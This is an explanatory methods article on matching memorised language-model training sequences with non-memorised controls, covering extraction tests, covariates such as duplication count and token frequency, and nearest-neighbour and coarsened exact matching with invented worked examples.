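# Matching memorised text sequences with non-memorised controls: procedures and balance checks

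## What counts as memorised, and why a control must be matched

A language model learns by predicting the text of a large corpus one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The trained model can write fluent new text, but it can also reproduce parts of the corpus word for word, such as software licences, verses of scripture, web page boilerplate, and occasionally a passage that appeared only once or twice in training. Researchers call this memorisation, and they study it because the reproduced text may be private or under copyright, and because it lets them investigate how a network stores a particular piece of text.

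Many of these studies compare sequences that the model recites with sequences that it does not, and look for differences between the two groups, for instance in the activity of the model's layers or the effect of switching off a component. But the groups seldom differ in recitation alone. The recited sequences have usually occurred more often in training, and they may also differ in length, vocabulary and the kind of text they come from. Any of these other differences could produce the result that the researcher finds. Matching means choosing non-recited sequences, the controls, that resemble the recited ones in such respects.

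*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses "matched" in a different sense. It studies how recitation changes when attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, are removed from a model. Its "matched" controls are a sample of non-recited sequences equal in number to the recited ones. Equal numbers make the statistics convenient, but they don't control for differences in repetition or vocabulary.

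### The prefix test

Researchers classify a training sequence as memorised or non-memorised by giving the model the beginning and checking whether it produces the rest. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested the Pythia models on 64-token sequences from their training data, the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes. The model receives the first 32 tokens and generates the next 32 by greedy decoding, appending the token with the highest probability at each step. The sequence counts as memorised only if all 32 generated tokens match the training text.

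*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the general definition. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain some *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* from *p* under greedy decoding. The paper used 50-token continuations. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that a 50-token prefix with a 50-token continuation is now a common setting.

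Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model when they prompted it with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450. So about a third of such sequences would serve as controls under the short prompt but count as memorised under the long one.

Repeating the same test can give a different result. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, reran the 32-token test on sequences from the published list of what the Pythia models memorise, and between 10% and 20% failed. Only a small fraction of tokens were wrong, and the researchers suspect small numerical differences in hardware and software. Anyone who uses a published list should therefore repeat the test on both the memorised sequences and the controls. A model can also predict many of the tokens in a sequence that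 fails the test. About 10,000 steps into training, Pythia-1B already ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, and for slightly more than half that share in the controls.

### Memorised and seen are different things

A text that was in the training data is a member, and a text that was not is a non-member. A model's failure to recite a text does not show that the text is a non-member. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the 50-token continuation for 37 passages (0.74%) and failed to do so for the other 4,963, which were also members.

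A passage from a 2022 Wikipedia entry that OLMo 2 fails to complete is a non-memorised member of the training data, and so a possible control. A passage from a 2024 entry, written after the model's training data ended, is a non-member, so it would not count as memorised even if the model completed it.

Non-members are useful for measuring how often a model completes text merely because the text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues drew 5,000 non-member passages from 2024 entries. When the continuation was only 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of members and 1.84% of non-members, so roughly 24% of the apparent recitation did not require memory of the passage. At 50 tokens, the non-member rate fell to 0.04%. But a researcher who wants to know how a model stores text should take controls from among the members, because non-members differ from memorised passages both in not being stored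 and in never having been seen in training.

Non-membership is also hard to guarantee. Cooper and colleagues used a recent novel, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, as a non-member, but it repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and they had to remove those passages.

### Four properties that can mislead

A property on which the two groups should be alike is a covariate. Four of them come up in almost every study of memorisation.

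Duplication count is the number of times a sequence occurs word for word in the training data. If the memorised sequences occurred hundreds of times each and the controls once, a layer that responds to any familiar text, whether or not the model can recite it, will separate the two groups, and the researcher will report it as a memorisation layer. Eichin and colleagues guarded against this by splitting both groups at five occurrences. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to push the model away from their frequently repeated memorised sequences, so those sequences needed repetition to stay memorised. The control groups did not show this pattern, so repetition alone is a poor explanation for it. Repetition can't be ruled out, though, because "more than five" covers anything from six copies to six thousand. Studies should also state which stretch of text they count. Prashanth and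 colleagues counted copies of the 32-token continuation, which may occur more often than the whole sequence.

Sequences that all have 64 tokens are already matched on length. When length varies, longer prompts raise the chance of recitation and also give attention heads more positions to attend to. If heads then attend further back on memorised text, the cause could be prompt length rather than memorisation.

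Token frequency describes how common a sequence's individual tokens are in the corpus, usually as a mean, median or minimum. Prashanth and colleagues found that sequences with few copies are more likely to be memorised if they contain no rare tokens. Unmatched controls will therefore tend to contain more rare tokens. This matters especially for claims about a model's lowest layers, which are closest to the input tokens. Eichin and colleagues located much of memorisation in those layers, and a difference in vocabulary could plausibly appear there too.

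Domain is the source or kind of text. In the Pythia models, the recited code is largely web-development boilerplate, while the recited prose tends to be licences, liturgy and legal language. If code makes up half of the memorised group but a tenth of the controls, an attention head that tracks closing brackets will appear to be involved in recitation. Eichin and colleagues excluded code. Adjusting for domain afterwards with a single correction may not be enough, because nobody yet knows whether repetition has the same effect in code as in prose (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*).

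### A case-control study in disguise

The vocabulary of matching theory fits this subject imperfectly. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines matching as any method that aims to equate the distribution of covariates in a treated group and a control group. She has in mind a treatment that happens at some point in time, covariates from before it, and an outcome after it, such as whether a patient recovers after receiving a drug.

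Memorisation is a result of training rather than a treatment the researcher assigns, and the researcher learns which sequences are memorised only after training ends. Matching algorithms can still use "memorised" as the treatment label, because they need only a label with two values. But the difference between the groups after matching cannot be interpreted as a treatment effect.

Matching memorised sequences with non-memorised ones more closely resembles a case-control study in medicine, in which an epidemiologist gathers people who have a disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), then looks back for differences in what they were exposed to. Here the memorised sequences are the cases and the non-memorised sequences are the controls. According to *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to drawing causal assumptions as graphs, matching prevents confounding, the distortion that arises when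 a third factor is tied to both exposure and outcome, if researchers form groups by exposure and follow them forward. In a case-control study, matching mainly improves statistical precision, and it can introduce a new bias that the analysis then has to remove.

Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, demonstrates this with invented numbers. In his population, an exposure doubles the odds of disease among both the young and the old. The old have more disease and less exposure, so pooling the ages gives an odds ratio of 0.86, as if the exposure were mildly protective. When Pearce draws 390 controls with the same ages as his 390 cases, the pooled odds ratio rises to 1.68, which is closer but still wrong. He recovers 2.00 only when he calculates the odds ratio within each age group and combines the results.

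In the case of memorisation, "young" and "old" can stand for code and prose, and the exposure can be a property such as having no rare tokens. A researcher who wants to know how much that property raises the odds of memorisation must match on domain and also keep domain in the analysis. Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias*, dispute part of this account and argue that matching may control more of the original confounding when the match is exact. Keeping the matched variables in the analysis is an easy precaution whoever is right.

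Pooling matched data across groups can distort an odds ratio, but it does not distort a plain difference in averages. In Pearce's example, 46% of the cases and 34% of the matched controls had the exposure, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap is about 9 points in the young group and 13 in the old, and the average of the two, weighted by the number of cases, is also 12. So this distortion does not affect a study that measures only how much more active a given layer is, on average, for memorised sequences than for well-matched controls.

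### Matching on too much

Matching on too many properties can also be a mistake, because it can hide a real association. Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002), in *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, describe a matched case-control study of workers at British Nuclear Fuels. Earlier studies of whole groups of workers had found that leukaemia risk was associated with cumulative radiation dose, but the matched study contradicted them. After examining how the matching factors related to dose, the researchers concluded that the matching had probably hidden the association, because controls chosen to resemble the cases so closely had also received similar doses.

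*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes the usual form of overmatching, in which the matching variables matter little for the disease but are so strongly tied to the exposure that nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure. Such sets contribute almost no information. Dropping the matching does not always help, though. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* warns that when a factor is related to both exposure and disease, matched controls bias the estimate towards no effect, but random controls give a worse bias away from no effect.

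Pearce gives the example of a study of poverty and death that uses living siblings as controls. Poverty runs in families, so the dead and their living siblings are about equally poor. The equivalent in a corpus would be to use the next passage of the same licence as the control for each memorised passage. The two passages would match almost perfectly on domain and duplication count, but also on anything else that all passages of the document share, perhaps including the internal activity under study.

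### The question decides the covariates

Whether a variable belongs in the match depends on what the comparison is for, and researchers on memorisation have at least three different aims.

Some researchers want to describe what differs inside a model between sequences that appeared equally often in its training data. For this purpose, all four covariates should be equal and the internal measurements free to vary. Stuart mentions that researchers also use matching for descriptive questions, such as those about racial disparities.

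Other researchers want to know what causes memorisation, so they must not match on the suspected cause. A study of the effect of repetition, for example, cannot use groups with equal duplication counts. Carlini and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of each length from every band of duplication, which kept length constant while repetition varied. They found that extraction rises steadily with the logarithm of the duplication count. Their sampling did not hold domain or token frequency constant, so the trend includes the effects of any uncontrolled property that correlates with repetition.

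The strictest causal comparison needs more than one model. Counterfactual memorisation, which Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use as their benchmark, is the difference

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[L(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}[L(A(S'), x)]$$

where $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on the dataset $S$, and $L$ measures how well that model does on the text $x$. The first term averages over models that trained on $x$ and the second over models that did not. The treatment here is presence in the training data, which a researcher really can assign. It is expensive: for 50 short texts, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small model 50 times for each random seed.

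Matching mostly hinders attempts to predict which sequences a model will memorise. Prashanth and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the Pile's memorised sequences and a random 3% of the whole corpus, with inputs including duplication count and token frequencies. Additional copies raised the chance of memorisation among sequences with at most five copies, but hardly mattered above that. A sample matched on duplication could not have revealed this. Eichin and colleagues left duplication out of their own predictor because their groups were already balanced on it. Their best version, 10,000 steps into training, classified 90.6% of sequences correctly, but half of their 128 sequences were memorised. In a corpus where memorised text is a small minority, the same predictor would raise many more false alarms for each correct detection.

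### Loss after training, difficulty before it

Loss, the fifth variable, causes more confusion than the other four. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is the average, over tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. Memorised sequences have low loss, so it seems fair to give them controls with equally low loss.

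Matching controls on loss is probably a mistake in a study of how models store text. A sequence passes the prefix test when the model ranks every correct token first, and a token ranked first usually has a high probability. Low loss on the continuation is therefore nearly equivalent to passing the test. Controls with the same loss will often be sequences that the model reproduces except for a token or two. The model has then stored both groups about equally well, and the storage mechanism will look the same in both. Under Stuart's rule, researchers should never match on a variable that the treatment may have affected, such as loss. If accounting for such a variable seems essential, it belongs in the later analysis.

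Some researchers have matched controls on loss, even though this removes some of the contrast between memorised and non-memorised sequences. How much it removes seems to depend on how often the text is repeated. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Prashanth and colleagues found that the perplexities of the two groups differ most at six copies and are nearly indistinguishable among heavily repeated text. Matching on loss would therefore remove the most contrast where copies are few.

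Matching on difficulty makes sense because some text is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen it. Tiwari and colleagues examined sequences that the usual test labels as memorised in the largest OPT and Llama models they tried, and judged 55% to 90% of them to be consistent with statistically common text. A comparison that ignores this may end up measuring predictability instead of memorisation. Researchers therefore need to match on a measure of difficulty that the model's exposure to the text cannot have changed.

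An early checkpoint of the same model is an obvious candidate, but it must precede the first occurrence of the text in training. Eichin and colleagues found that the losses of repeated memorised sequences separate from those of controls by step 256, and the losses of rare ones by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. For a text with thousands of copies, a checkpoint from before the first copy may be able to predict almost nothing.

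Another option is to use the loss of a model trained on a different corpus, which is a reasonable stand-in for difficulty. Carlini and colleagues gave their Pile sequences to GPT-2, which was trained on another corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile, and its successes were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The stand-in is imperfect because both corpora come from the internet, and a widely copied licence may well be in each. The score that Tiwari and colleagues propose is less suitable. It divides the probability of a continuation after its own prefix by its average probability after randomly drawn prefixes, and both figures come from the trained model, so exposure may have altered them.

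### The order of work

Stuart divides a matching study into design and analysis, and keeps the outcome out of sight until the design is finished. Applied to memorised text, the order is:

1. Choose the covariates, according to the question.
2. Choose a distance, that is, a rule for how alike two sequences are on those covariates together.
3. Match, using that distance.
4. Check balance, meaning whether the two groups now have similar distributions on every covariate. If they do not, return to the earlier steps.
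5. Only then look at the model's internals.

The prefix test has to come before matching because it defines the groups. Researchers must not look at the outcomes the study will report, such as activations, attention patterns and the effects of removing components, until matching is finished. If they haven't seen these outcomes, they can repeat the matching ten times and keep the version with the best balance without steering towards a result.

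Stuart advises being generous when choosing covariates, because omitting one that matters can bias the result badly, while including one that does not matter usually reduces precision slightly. But each added covariate makes exact matches harder to find. Stuart cites a 1947 study in which Chapin required exact agreement on six categories and obtained 23 pairs from 671 treated people and 523 controls.

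## Theory of nearest-neighbour matching

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each memorised sequence with the closest control, whereas Chapin required exact agreement. Most memorised sequences then get a control, but few pairs agree exactly. How much the remaining differences matter depends mainly on the number of covariates and on whether there are enough controls in every part of the covariate range.

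### From covariates to a distance

For sequences of equal length, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of each duplication count. Ten extra copies mean a lot to a sequence that has two and almost nothing to one that has 40,000.
2. Divide each covariate by its standard deviation. Otherwise the covariate with the widest spread will dominate the distance.
3. Exclude every candidate from a different domain.
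4. Compute the distance from the memorised sequence to each remaining candidate.
5. Pick the candidate with the smallest distance.
6. Accept the pair only if it falls within the caliper, the largest gap that the researcher will tolerate.

A caliper can apply to the whole distance or to one important covariate, such as the count. For a single covariate, it is better to exclude candidates outside the caliper before step 5, because the nearest candidate overall may fail the caliper while a slightly more distant one passes.

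The simplest distance is the Euclidean distance on the scaled covariates:

$$d_E(i,j)=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{x_{ik}-x_{jk}}{s_k}\right)^2}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the value of covariate $k$ for sequence $i$, and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of that covariate. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for correlation between covariates:

$$d_M(i,j)=\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x_i-x_j)}$$

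$x_i$ is the list of all covariate values for sequence $i$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each covariate varies and how the covariates vary together. Stuart takes $\Sigma$ from the whole control group when the treated group is of interest. She also omits the square root, but the nearest control is the same either way.

Suppose count and token frequency have a correlation of 0.8 in the candidate pool, because widely copied text tends to use common words. One candidate is one standard deviation above the memorised sequence on both covariates, and another is one standard deviation above it on count but one below on frequency. The Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.05 for the first, which fits the correlation, and 3.16 for the second, which goes against it. The Mahalanobis distance is useful when two covariates measure nearly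 the same thing, as mean and median token frequency do, because the Euclidean distance would count their common part twice. According to Stuart, it works best with continuous covariates, which is a good reason to leave domain out of the formula and match on it exactly.

### A worked example

The sequences below are invented, and each is 64 tokens long.

| Sequence | Group | Copies | log10 of copies | Mean log10 token frequency | Domain |
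|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | memorised | 3 | 0.48 | 5.0 | web |
| M2 | memorised | 12 | 1.08 | 4.6 | web |
| M3 | memorised | 90 | 1.95 | 4.4 | code |
| M4 | memorised | 40,000 | 4.60 | 4.9 | web |
| C1 | candidate | 2 | 0.30 | 5.1 | web |
| C2 | candidate | 4 | 0.60 | 4.2 | web |
| C3 | candidate | 10 | 1.00 | 4.7 | web |
| C4 | candidate | 15 | 1.18 | 4.6 | code |
| C5 | candidate | 60 | 1.78 | 4.3 | code |
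| C6 | candidate | 110 | 2.04 | 4.4 | web |
| C7 | candidate | 1,200 | 3.08 | 4.8 | web |

Among the seven candidates, the standard deviation is 0.95 for the log count and 0.31 for token frequency. The caliper is 0.2 in log10 count, so the two counts in a pair may differ by a factor of up to about 1.6.

M1 has 3 copies, and two web candidates fall within its caliper: C1 with 2 copies and C2 with 4. C2 is slightly closer on the log count (a gap of 0.12 against 0.18), but its tokens are typically about six times rarer than M1's. The Euclidean distance is 0.37 to C1 and 2.56 to C2, so M1 is matched with C1. C6 has the closest count to M3, but C6 is web text and M3 is code. Of the two code candidates, C4 has far too few copies, so M3 is matched with C5.

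| Memorised sequence | Nearest on log count alone | Match with equal domain and caliper | Gap in log10 count | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | C2 | C1 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| M2 | C3 | C3 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| M3 | C6 | C5 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| M4 | C7 | none | – | – |

The Mahalanobis distance gives the same pairs. Count and token frequency have a correlation of only −0.10 among these candidates, so the three distances change by less than 0.02.

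A suitable control for M4 would have roughly 25,000 to 63,000 copies, but the nearest candidate, C7, has 1,200. A caliper on the whole distance might not have prevented this match. Although the counts of M4 and C7 differ by a factor of 33, their distance is 1.63, which is less than the distance between M1 and C2. If repetition is a study's main concern, the caliper should apply to the count.

The caliper also changes which texts the study describes. The three remaining pairs cover text with 3 to 90 copies and provide no evidence about text like M4, which needs a different kind of comparison. Hu and He (2026), in *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)*, complain that researchers seldom make this change explicit, and recommend reporting how many treated units had no control available and how many remained after matching. Matching can exclude many treated units even when controls are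 plentiful. In a well-known job-training benchmark with 185 trainees and 15,992 potential controls, ordinary Mahalanobis matching retained only 67% of the trainees.

### Competition for controls

The easiest way to assign controls is the greedy method. The researcher takes the memorised sequences one at a time, gives each the nearest control still available, and removes that control from the pool. Weerasingha and Higgins (2023) point out in *Demystifying Statistical Matching Algorithms for Big Data* that the result can depend on the order in which the sequences are taken.

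The order of matching doesn't affect the worked example, because M1, M2 and M3 each have a different nearest control. Suppose the researcher adds M5, a memorised web sequence with 2 copies and a token frequency of 5.2. Only C1 lies within its caliper. If the researcher matches M1 first, M1 gets C1 and M5 has no match. If the researcher matches M5 first, M5 gets C1 and M1 gets C2, which has much rarer tokens.

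Optimal matching considers all the assignments together. Its usual form chooses, from the solutions with the most pairs, the one with the smallest total distance. Here it would keep both pairs, M5–C1 and M1–C2. That isn't obviously an improvement, since M1–C2 is a poor match on vocabulary. A second caliper, on token frequency, would rule out that pair.

In theory, greedy matching can produce a much larger total distance than optimal matching. Weerasingha and Higgins cite a result that the ratio of greedy to optimal total distance can grow roughly as the number of units to the power 0.58, even for well-behaved distances. In practice, the choice often matters less. Stuart reports Gu and Rosenbaum's finding that optimal matching selects about the same controls as greedy matching but distributes them better among the treated units. Greedy matching may therefore be good enough for comparing group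 averages, but a study that examines individual pairs has more to gain from optimal matching.

Computing time can be a problem for either method. With 100,000 memorised sequences and a million candidates, there are 100 billion distances to compute. Weerasingha and Higgins favour restricting in advance which units may form a pair. Requiring equal domains and setting a caliper on the count does this without adding computing time, because the researcher can sort each domain by count and look only at nearby candidates.

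When good controls are abundant, each memorised sequence can be matched to more than one. For M1, the second control would be C2. Adding controls makes the averages more precise, but the second-nearest control is by definition no closer than the nearest. *Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which more matches make better use of the available controls but bring in distant ones, which can increase the bias considerably.

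Using more matches also brings quickly diminishing gains in precision. For matching with replacement on one continuous covariate, Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, show that the variance is less than 50% above the theoretical minimum with one match and less than 10% above it with five. A researcher can also let the number of matches vary, so that a sequence with three close controls keeps all three, each weighted one third, and a sequence with one close control keeps one.

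Matching without replacement uses each control at most once. Matching with replacement lets several memorised sequences share a control, so M1 and M5 could both have C1. Each memorised sequence then gets its nearest candidate, so the order of matching doesn't matter and the greedy method minimises total distance.

Matching with replacement may leave the comparison resting on very few texts. If 200 heavily repeated sequences share one control, any peculiarity of that control enters the average 200 times. Stuart advises monitoring how often each control appears and weighting the analysis accordingly. Replacement also does not always produce more similar groups. Weerasingha and Higgins mention simulations in which one-to-one matching without replacement usually gave the smaller difference in covariate means.

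### The error that inexact pairs leave

Suppose a researcher measures $Y$, the activity of some layer, in every sequence. Let $\mu_1(x)$ be the expected activity for memorised sequences with covariates $x$, and $\mu_0(x)$ the expected activity for non-memorised sequences with the same covariates. The researcher wants to know the average of $\mu_1(x_i)-\mu_0(x_i)$ over the memorised sequences. But the control for sequence $i$, written $j(i)$, has slightly different covariates, so the expected difference within the pair is

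$$\mu_1(x_i)-\mu_0(x_{j(i)})=\underbrace{\mu_1(x_i)-\mu_0(x_i)}_{\text{difference of interest}}+\underbrace{\mu_0(x_i)-\mu_0(x_{j(i)})}_{\text{error from the gap}}$$

The error in the average over $n$ pairs is therefore

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mu_0(x_i)-\mu_0(x_{j(i)})\right]$$

$B$ is zero if every pair agrees exactly on the covariates. It is also zero if the covariates are unrelated to the layer's activity, however poor the matches are.

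Suppose activity in non-memorised text rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in copies and by 1 for every unit of mean log token frequency. The errors are then −0.01 for M1–C1, −0.06 for M2–C3 and 0.19 for M3–C5, which average to 0.04. Matching on count alone would have given M1–C2, M2–C3 and M3–C6, with an average error of 0.21, not counting any difference between code and web text. If the researcher had dropped the caliper and paired M4 with C7, that one pair would have raised the average error from 0.04 to 0.24.

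In the formula, $B$ is the average of $\mu_0$ over the memorised sequences minus its average over the chosen controls, so it depends on which controls the study uses, not on how they are paired with the memorised sequences. This is why greedy matching usually does well enough for group averages. Errors of opposite sign also cancel, as they partly did here.

They may not cancel, though. All three controls in the example have fewer copies than their memorised partners, by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Abadie and Imbens show that a nearest neighbour lies, on average, slightly towards the region where candidates are denser. If non-memorised text becomes scarcer as counts rise, the controls will therefore tend to have slightly too few copies. Standardised differences (differences in means divided by a standard deviation) can reveal this shortfall.

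### How many covariates a match can bear

With more covariates, the candidates spread out over a larger space and the nearest one is further away. Abadie and Imbens show that with $N$ sequences and $k$ continuous covariates, the typical distance to the nearest candidate shrinks only as $N^{-1/k}$. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 candidates and covariates that each run from 0 to 1, this distance is 0.0001 with one covariate, 0.01 with two, 0.1 with four and 0.32 with eight. With four covariates, halving the distance takes sixteen times as many candidates.

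The gaps can be ignored if the error they cause is much smaller than the sampling error, the chance variation in any average, which shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$. Abadie and Imbens proved that this holds for one continuous covariate. For $k > 1$ continuous covariates, their proof requires the pool of controls to grow faster than the number of treated units raised to the power $k/2$. With four, the pool would have to grow faster than the square of the number of memorised sequences. Covariates with a few fixed values, such as domain, don't count towards $k$ in large samples, because a researcher can match them exactly. The same should be true of low duplication counts, since a large corpus is likely to contain many non-memorised sequences with, for example, exactly three copies.

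Jin (2026), in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, obtains a less restrictive limit by accounting for errors that cancel out. She studies one-to-one matching without replacement that minimises the total squared distance. With up to three continuous covariates, the error is negligible in large samples even if the pool of controls grows no faster than the treated group. The error can be as large as the sampling error with four covariates, and larger with more than four.

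In her simulations, 95% confidence intervals became less reliable beyond the limit. With 5,000 units in total, they contained the true value 94% of the time with three covariates, 92% with four and 72% with six. With six covariates and only 500 units, the figure was 85%. Coverage was worse in the larger sample because the intervals narrowed faster than the error shrank. Greedy and optimal matching gave nearly identical results throughout.

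Stuart applies a different standard from Jin in advising that Mahalanobis matching can work well with fewer than eight covariates. Matching on six covariates may remove most of the original difference between the groups but still leave too much for a valid confidence interval. For memorised sequences of fixed length, count and mean token frequency are two of the three continuous covariates that Jin allows before the unadjusted comparison becomes unreliable. The third could be the loss of a model trained on a different corpus.

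### Regression adjustment

Since the error comes from differences in $\mu_0$, a researcher can estimate $\mu_0$ and subtract them. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, developed this remedy. The researcher fits a regression that predicts the measurement from the covariates among the controls, and then shifts each control's value by the predicted effect of the gap:

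$$Y^{\text{adj}}_{j(i)}=Y_{j(i)}+\hat\mu_0(x_i)-\hat\mu_0(x_{j(i)})$$

In the pair M3–C5, the control has fewer copies and rarer tokens than the memorised sequence. If the regression recovers the slopes of 0.5 and 1 from the example, it adds 0.19 to C5's activity, which removes the error.

Matching is useful even when a regression can adjust for differences between sequences and their controls, because the regression will be somewhat wrong and the resulting error is proportional to the difference. Suppose it estimates the slope on count as 0.4 instead of 0.5. The error is 0.02 for M3–C5, where the counts are close, but 0.15 for M4–C7. The M4 figure also assumes that the line stays straight between 1,200 and 40,000 copies, which cannot be checked with any control in the pool. Stuart cites several studies in which regression alone increased the bias, because the groups were far apart and the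 true relationship was curved. She recommends using matching and regression together, so that the regression only has to correct small differences. In a simulation based on job-training data, Abadie and Imbens found that a simple version of this combination performed well compared with either method alone.

### Where memorised sequences outnumber the controls

Jin's result also assumes that fewer than half the units are treated at every covariate value. Sävje (2021), in *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement*, proves that without this assumption, matching without replacement is generally inconsistent, meaning that its estimate does not converge to the true value as the sample grows. Controls must outnumber treated units at every combination of covariates, not just overall.

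He illustrates this with a category that contains 10% of all units, three quarters of them treated. Each control can be used only once, so only a third of the treated units in the category can be matched within it. The others, 5% of the whole sample, have to be matched with controls from other categories. A larger sample would have the same proportions of treated units and controls, so the shortage would remain.

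Sävje also works out how large the error becomes. Start with all the covariate values at which at least half the sequences are memorised, and extend this region until it contains equal numbers of memorised and non-memorised sequences. If $R$ is the extended region that lets the two groups pair up at the smallest total distance, and $q$ is the share of all memorised sequences that lie in it, then the expected error approaches

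$$q\left(\mathbb{E}[\mu_0(x)\mid\text{memorised, in }R]-\mathbb{E}[\mu_0(x)\mid\text{non-memorised, in }R]\right)$$

Inside $R$, the study has to use every control, including poor matches. The error vanishes only if the covariate differences between the two groups in $R$ happen not to affect the average measurement. Sävje derived the result for matching on the probability of treatment and extended it to other distances, including Euclidean and Mahalanobis.

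In memorisation studies, a shortage of non-memorised controls is most likely at high duplication counts. Extraction rises with the number of copies, so a large model may well reproduce more than half of the text above some count. This depends on the model, the corpus and the prompt. A researcher can check by counting the memorised and non-memorised sequences in each band of duplication counts before matching.

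Suppose a sample contains 10,000 memorised and 90,000 non-memorised sequences, but only 600 of the memorised and 200 of the non-memorised sequences have more than 1,000 copies. Although controls are more plentiful overall, matching without replacement must pair at least 400 of the 600 heavily repeated memorised sequences with less repeated controls. If those controls have a tenth as many copies on average, and activity rises by 0.5 per tenfold increase as before, the average error is 0.02 over all 10,000 pairs but 0.33 over the 600 heavily repeated sequences. The error may therefore be tolerable in a study of memorised text in general but too large in a study of heavily repeated text.

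Drawing more controls at random from the corpus helps very little. Sävje gives the example of a new treatment that only some hospitals offer. Patients on the conventional treatment are easy to find, but most of the additional ones come from other hospitals. Likewise, most additional sequences from a corpus will have few copies. The researcher would have to search specifically for non-memorised text with many copies, and the corpus may not contain enough of it.

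Matching with replacement avoids the shortage as long as some suitable controls exist. In the example, the 600 memorised sequences could share the 200 controls, each used three times on average. A caliper also avoids the shortage by excluding memorised sequences that have no close control, but the estimate then applies only to the sequences that remain. To make the estimate consistent for the whole memorised group, Sävje suggests shrinking the caliper as the sample grows and reweighting the remaining pairs to represent the excluded sequences. Reweighting cannot make up for the exclusion of M4, because none of the remaining pairs has a count near 40,000.

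## Theory of coarsened exact matching

Like Chapin's method, coarsened exact matching requires exact agreement, but on ranges of values. A sequence with 12 copies can match one with 10 if the researcher has put both in the range 6–50. Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, compare choosing the ranges to choosing the bars in a histogram. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference to tolerate on each covariate, and learns afterwards how many sequences have a match. Nearest-neighbour matching without a caliper instead fixes the number of pairs in advance and sets no limit on the differences within them.

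### Bins, cells and weights

The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut each covariate into ranges, called bins. Domain already consists of categories and needs no cutting.
2. Label every sequence with its bins, for example "web, 6–50 copies". Sequences with the same label form a cell.
3. Drop every cell that lacks either memorised sequences or controls.
4. Weight the controls so that each cell counts equally in both groups.
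5. Return to the original covariate values for the analysis.

Each memorised sequence has a weight of 1. The weight of a control $i$ in cell $s$ is

$$w_i=\frac{m_C}{m_T}\cdot\frac{m_T^s}{m_C^s}$$

where $m_T$ and $m_C$ are the numbers of memorised sequences and controls that remain after step 3, and $m_T^s$ and $m_C^s$ are the numbers in cell $s$. The second fraction gives the controls in a cell the same total influence as the memorised sequences there. The first only scales the weights so that they add up to the number of controls.

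With exact domains and count bins of 1–5, 6–50, 51–500 and over 500, the worked example from the previous section gives these cells:

| Cell | Memorised | Controls | Weight of each control |
|---|---|---|---|
| web, 1–5 | M1 | C1, C2 | 0.625 |
| web, 6–50 | M2 | C3 | 1.25 |
| code, 6–50 | – | C4 | dropped |
| web, 51–500 | – | C6 | dropped |
| code, 51–500 | M3 | C5 | 1.25 |
| web, over 500 | M4 | C7 | 1.25 |

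Four memorised sequences and five controls remain, so the first fraction is 5/4. C1 and C2 share the influence that C3 has alone.

Weights can become very uneven. In the earlier example of a shortage, 600 of 10,000 memorised sequences and 200 of 90,000 non-memorised ones had more than 1,000 copies. If those 800 sequences formed one cell and all the others formed a second, each heavily repeated control would have a weight of 27 and every other control a weight of 0.94.

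Coarsened exact matching requires little computation because it gives each sequence one label and groups sequences with identical labels, instead of calculating a distance for every possible pair.

### What the bin width guarantees

Iacus, King and Porro (2011), in *Multivariate Matching Methods That Are Monotonic Imbalance Bounding*, prove that after weighting, the two group means of a covariate differ by at most the width of its widest bin. This is because two sequences in the same cell can't differ by more than the bin width, and the weights give each cell the same share of both groups. On a log10 scale, the copy-count bins 1–5, 6–50 and 51–500 are 0.70, 0.92 and 0.99 wide. A researcher who uses only these bins knows before matching that the weighted mean log counts will differ by at most 0.99.

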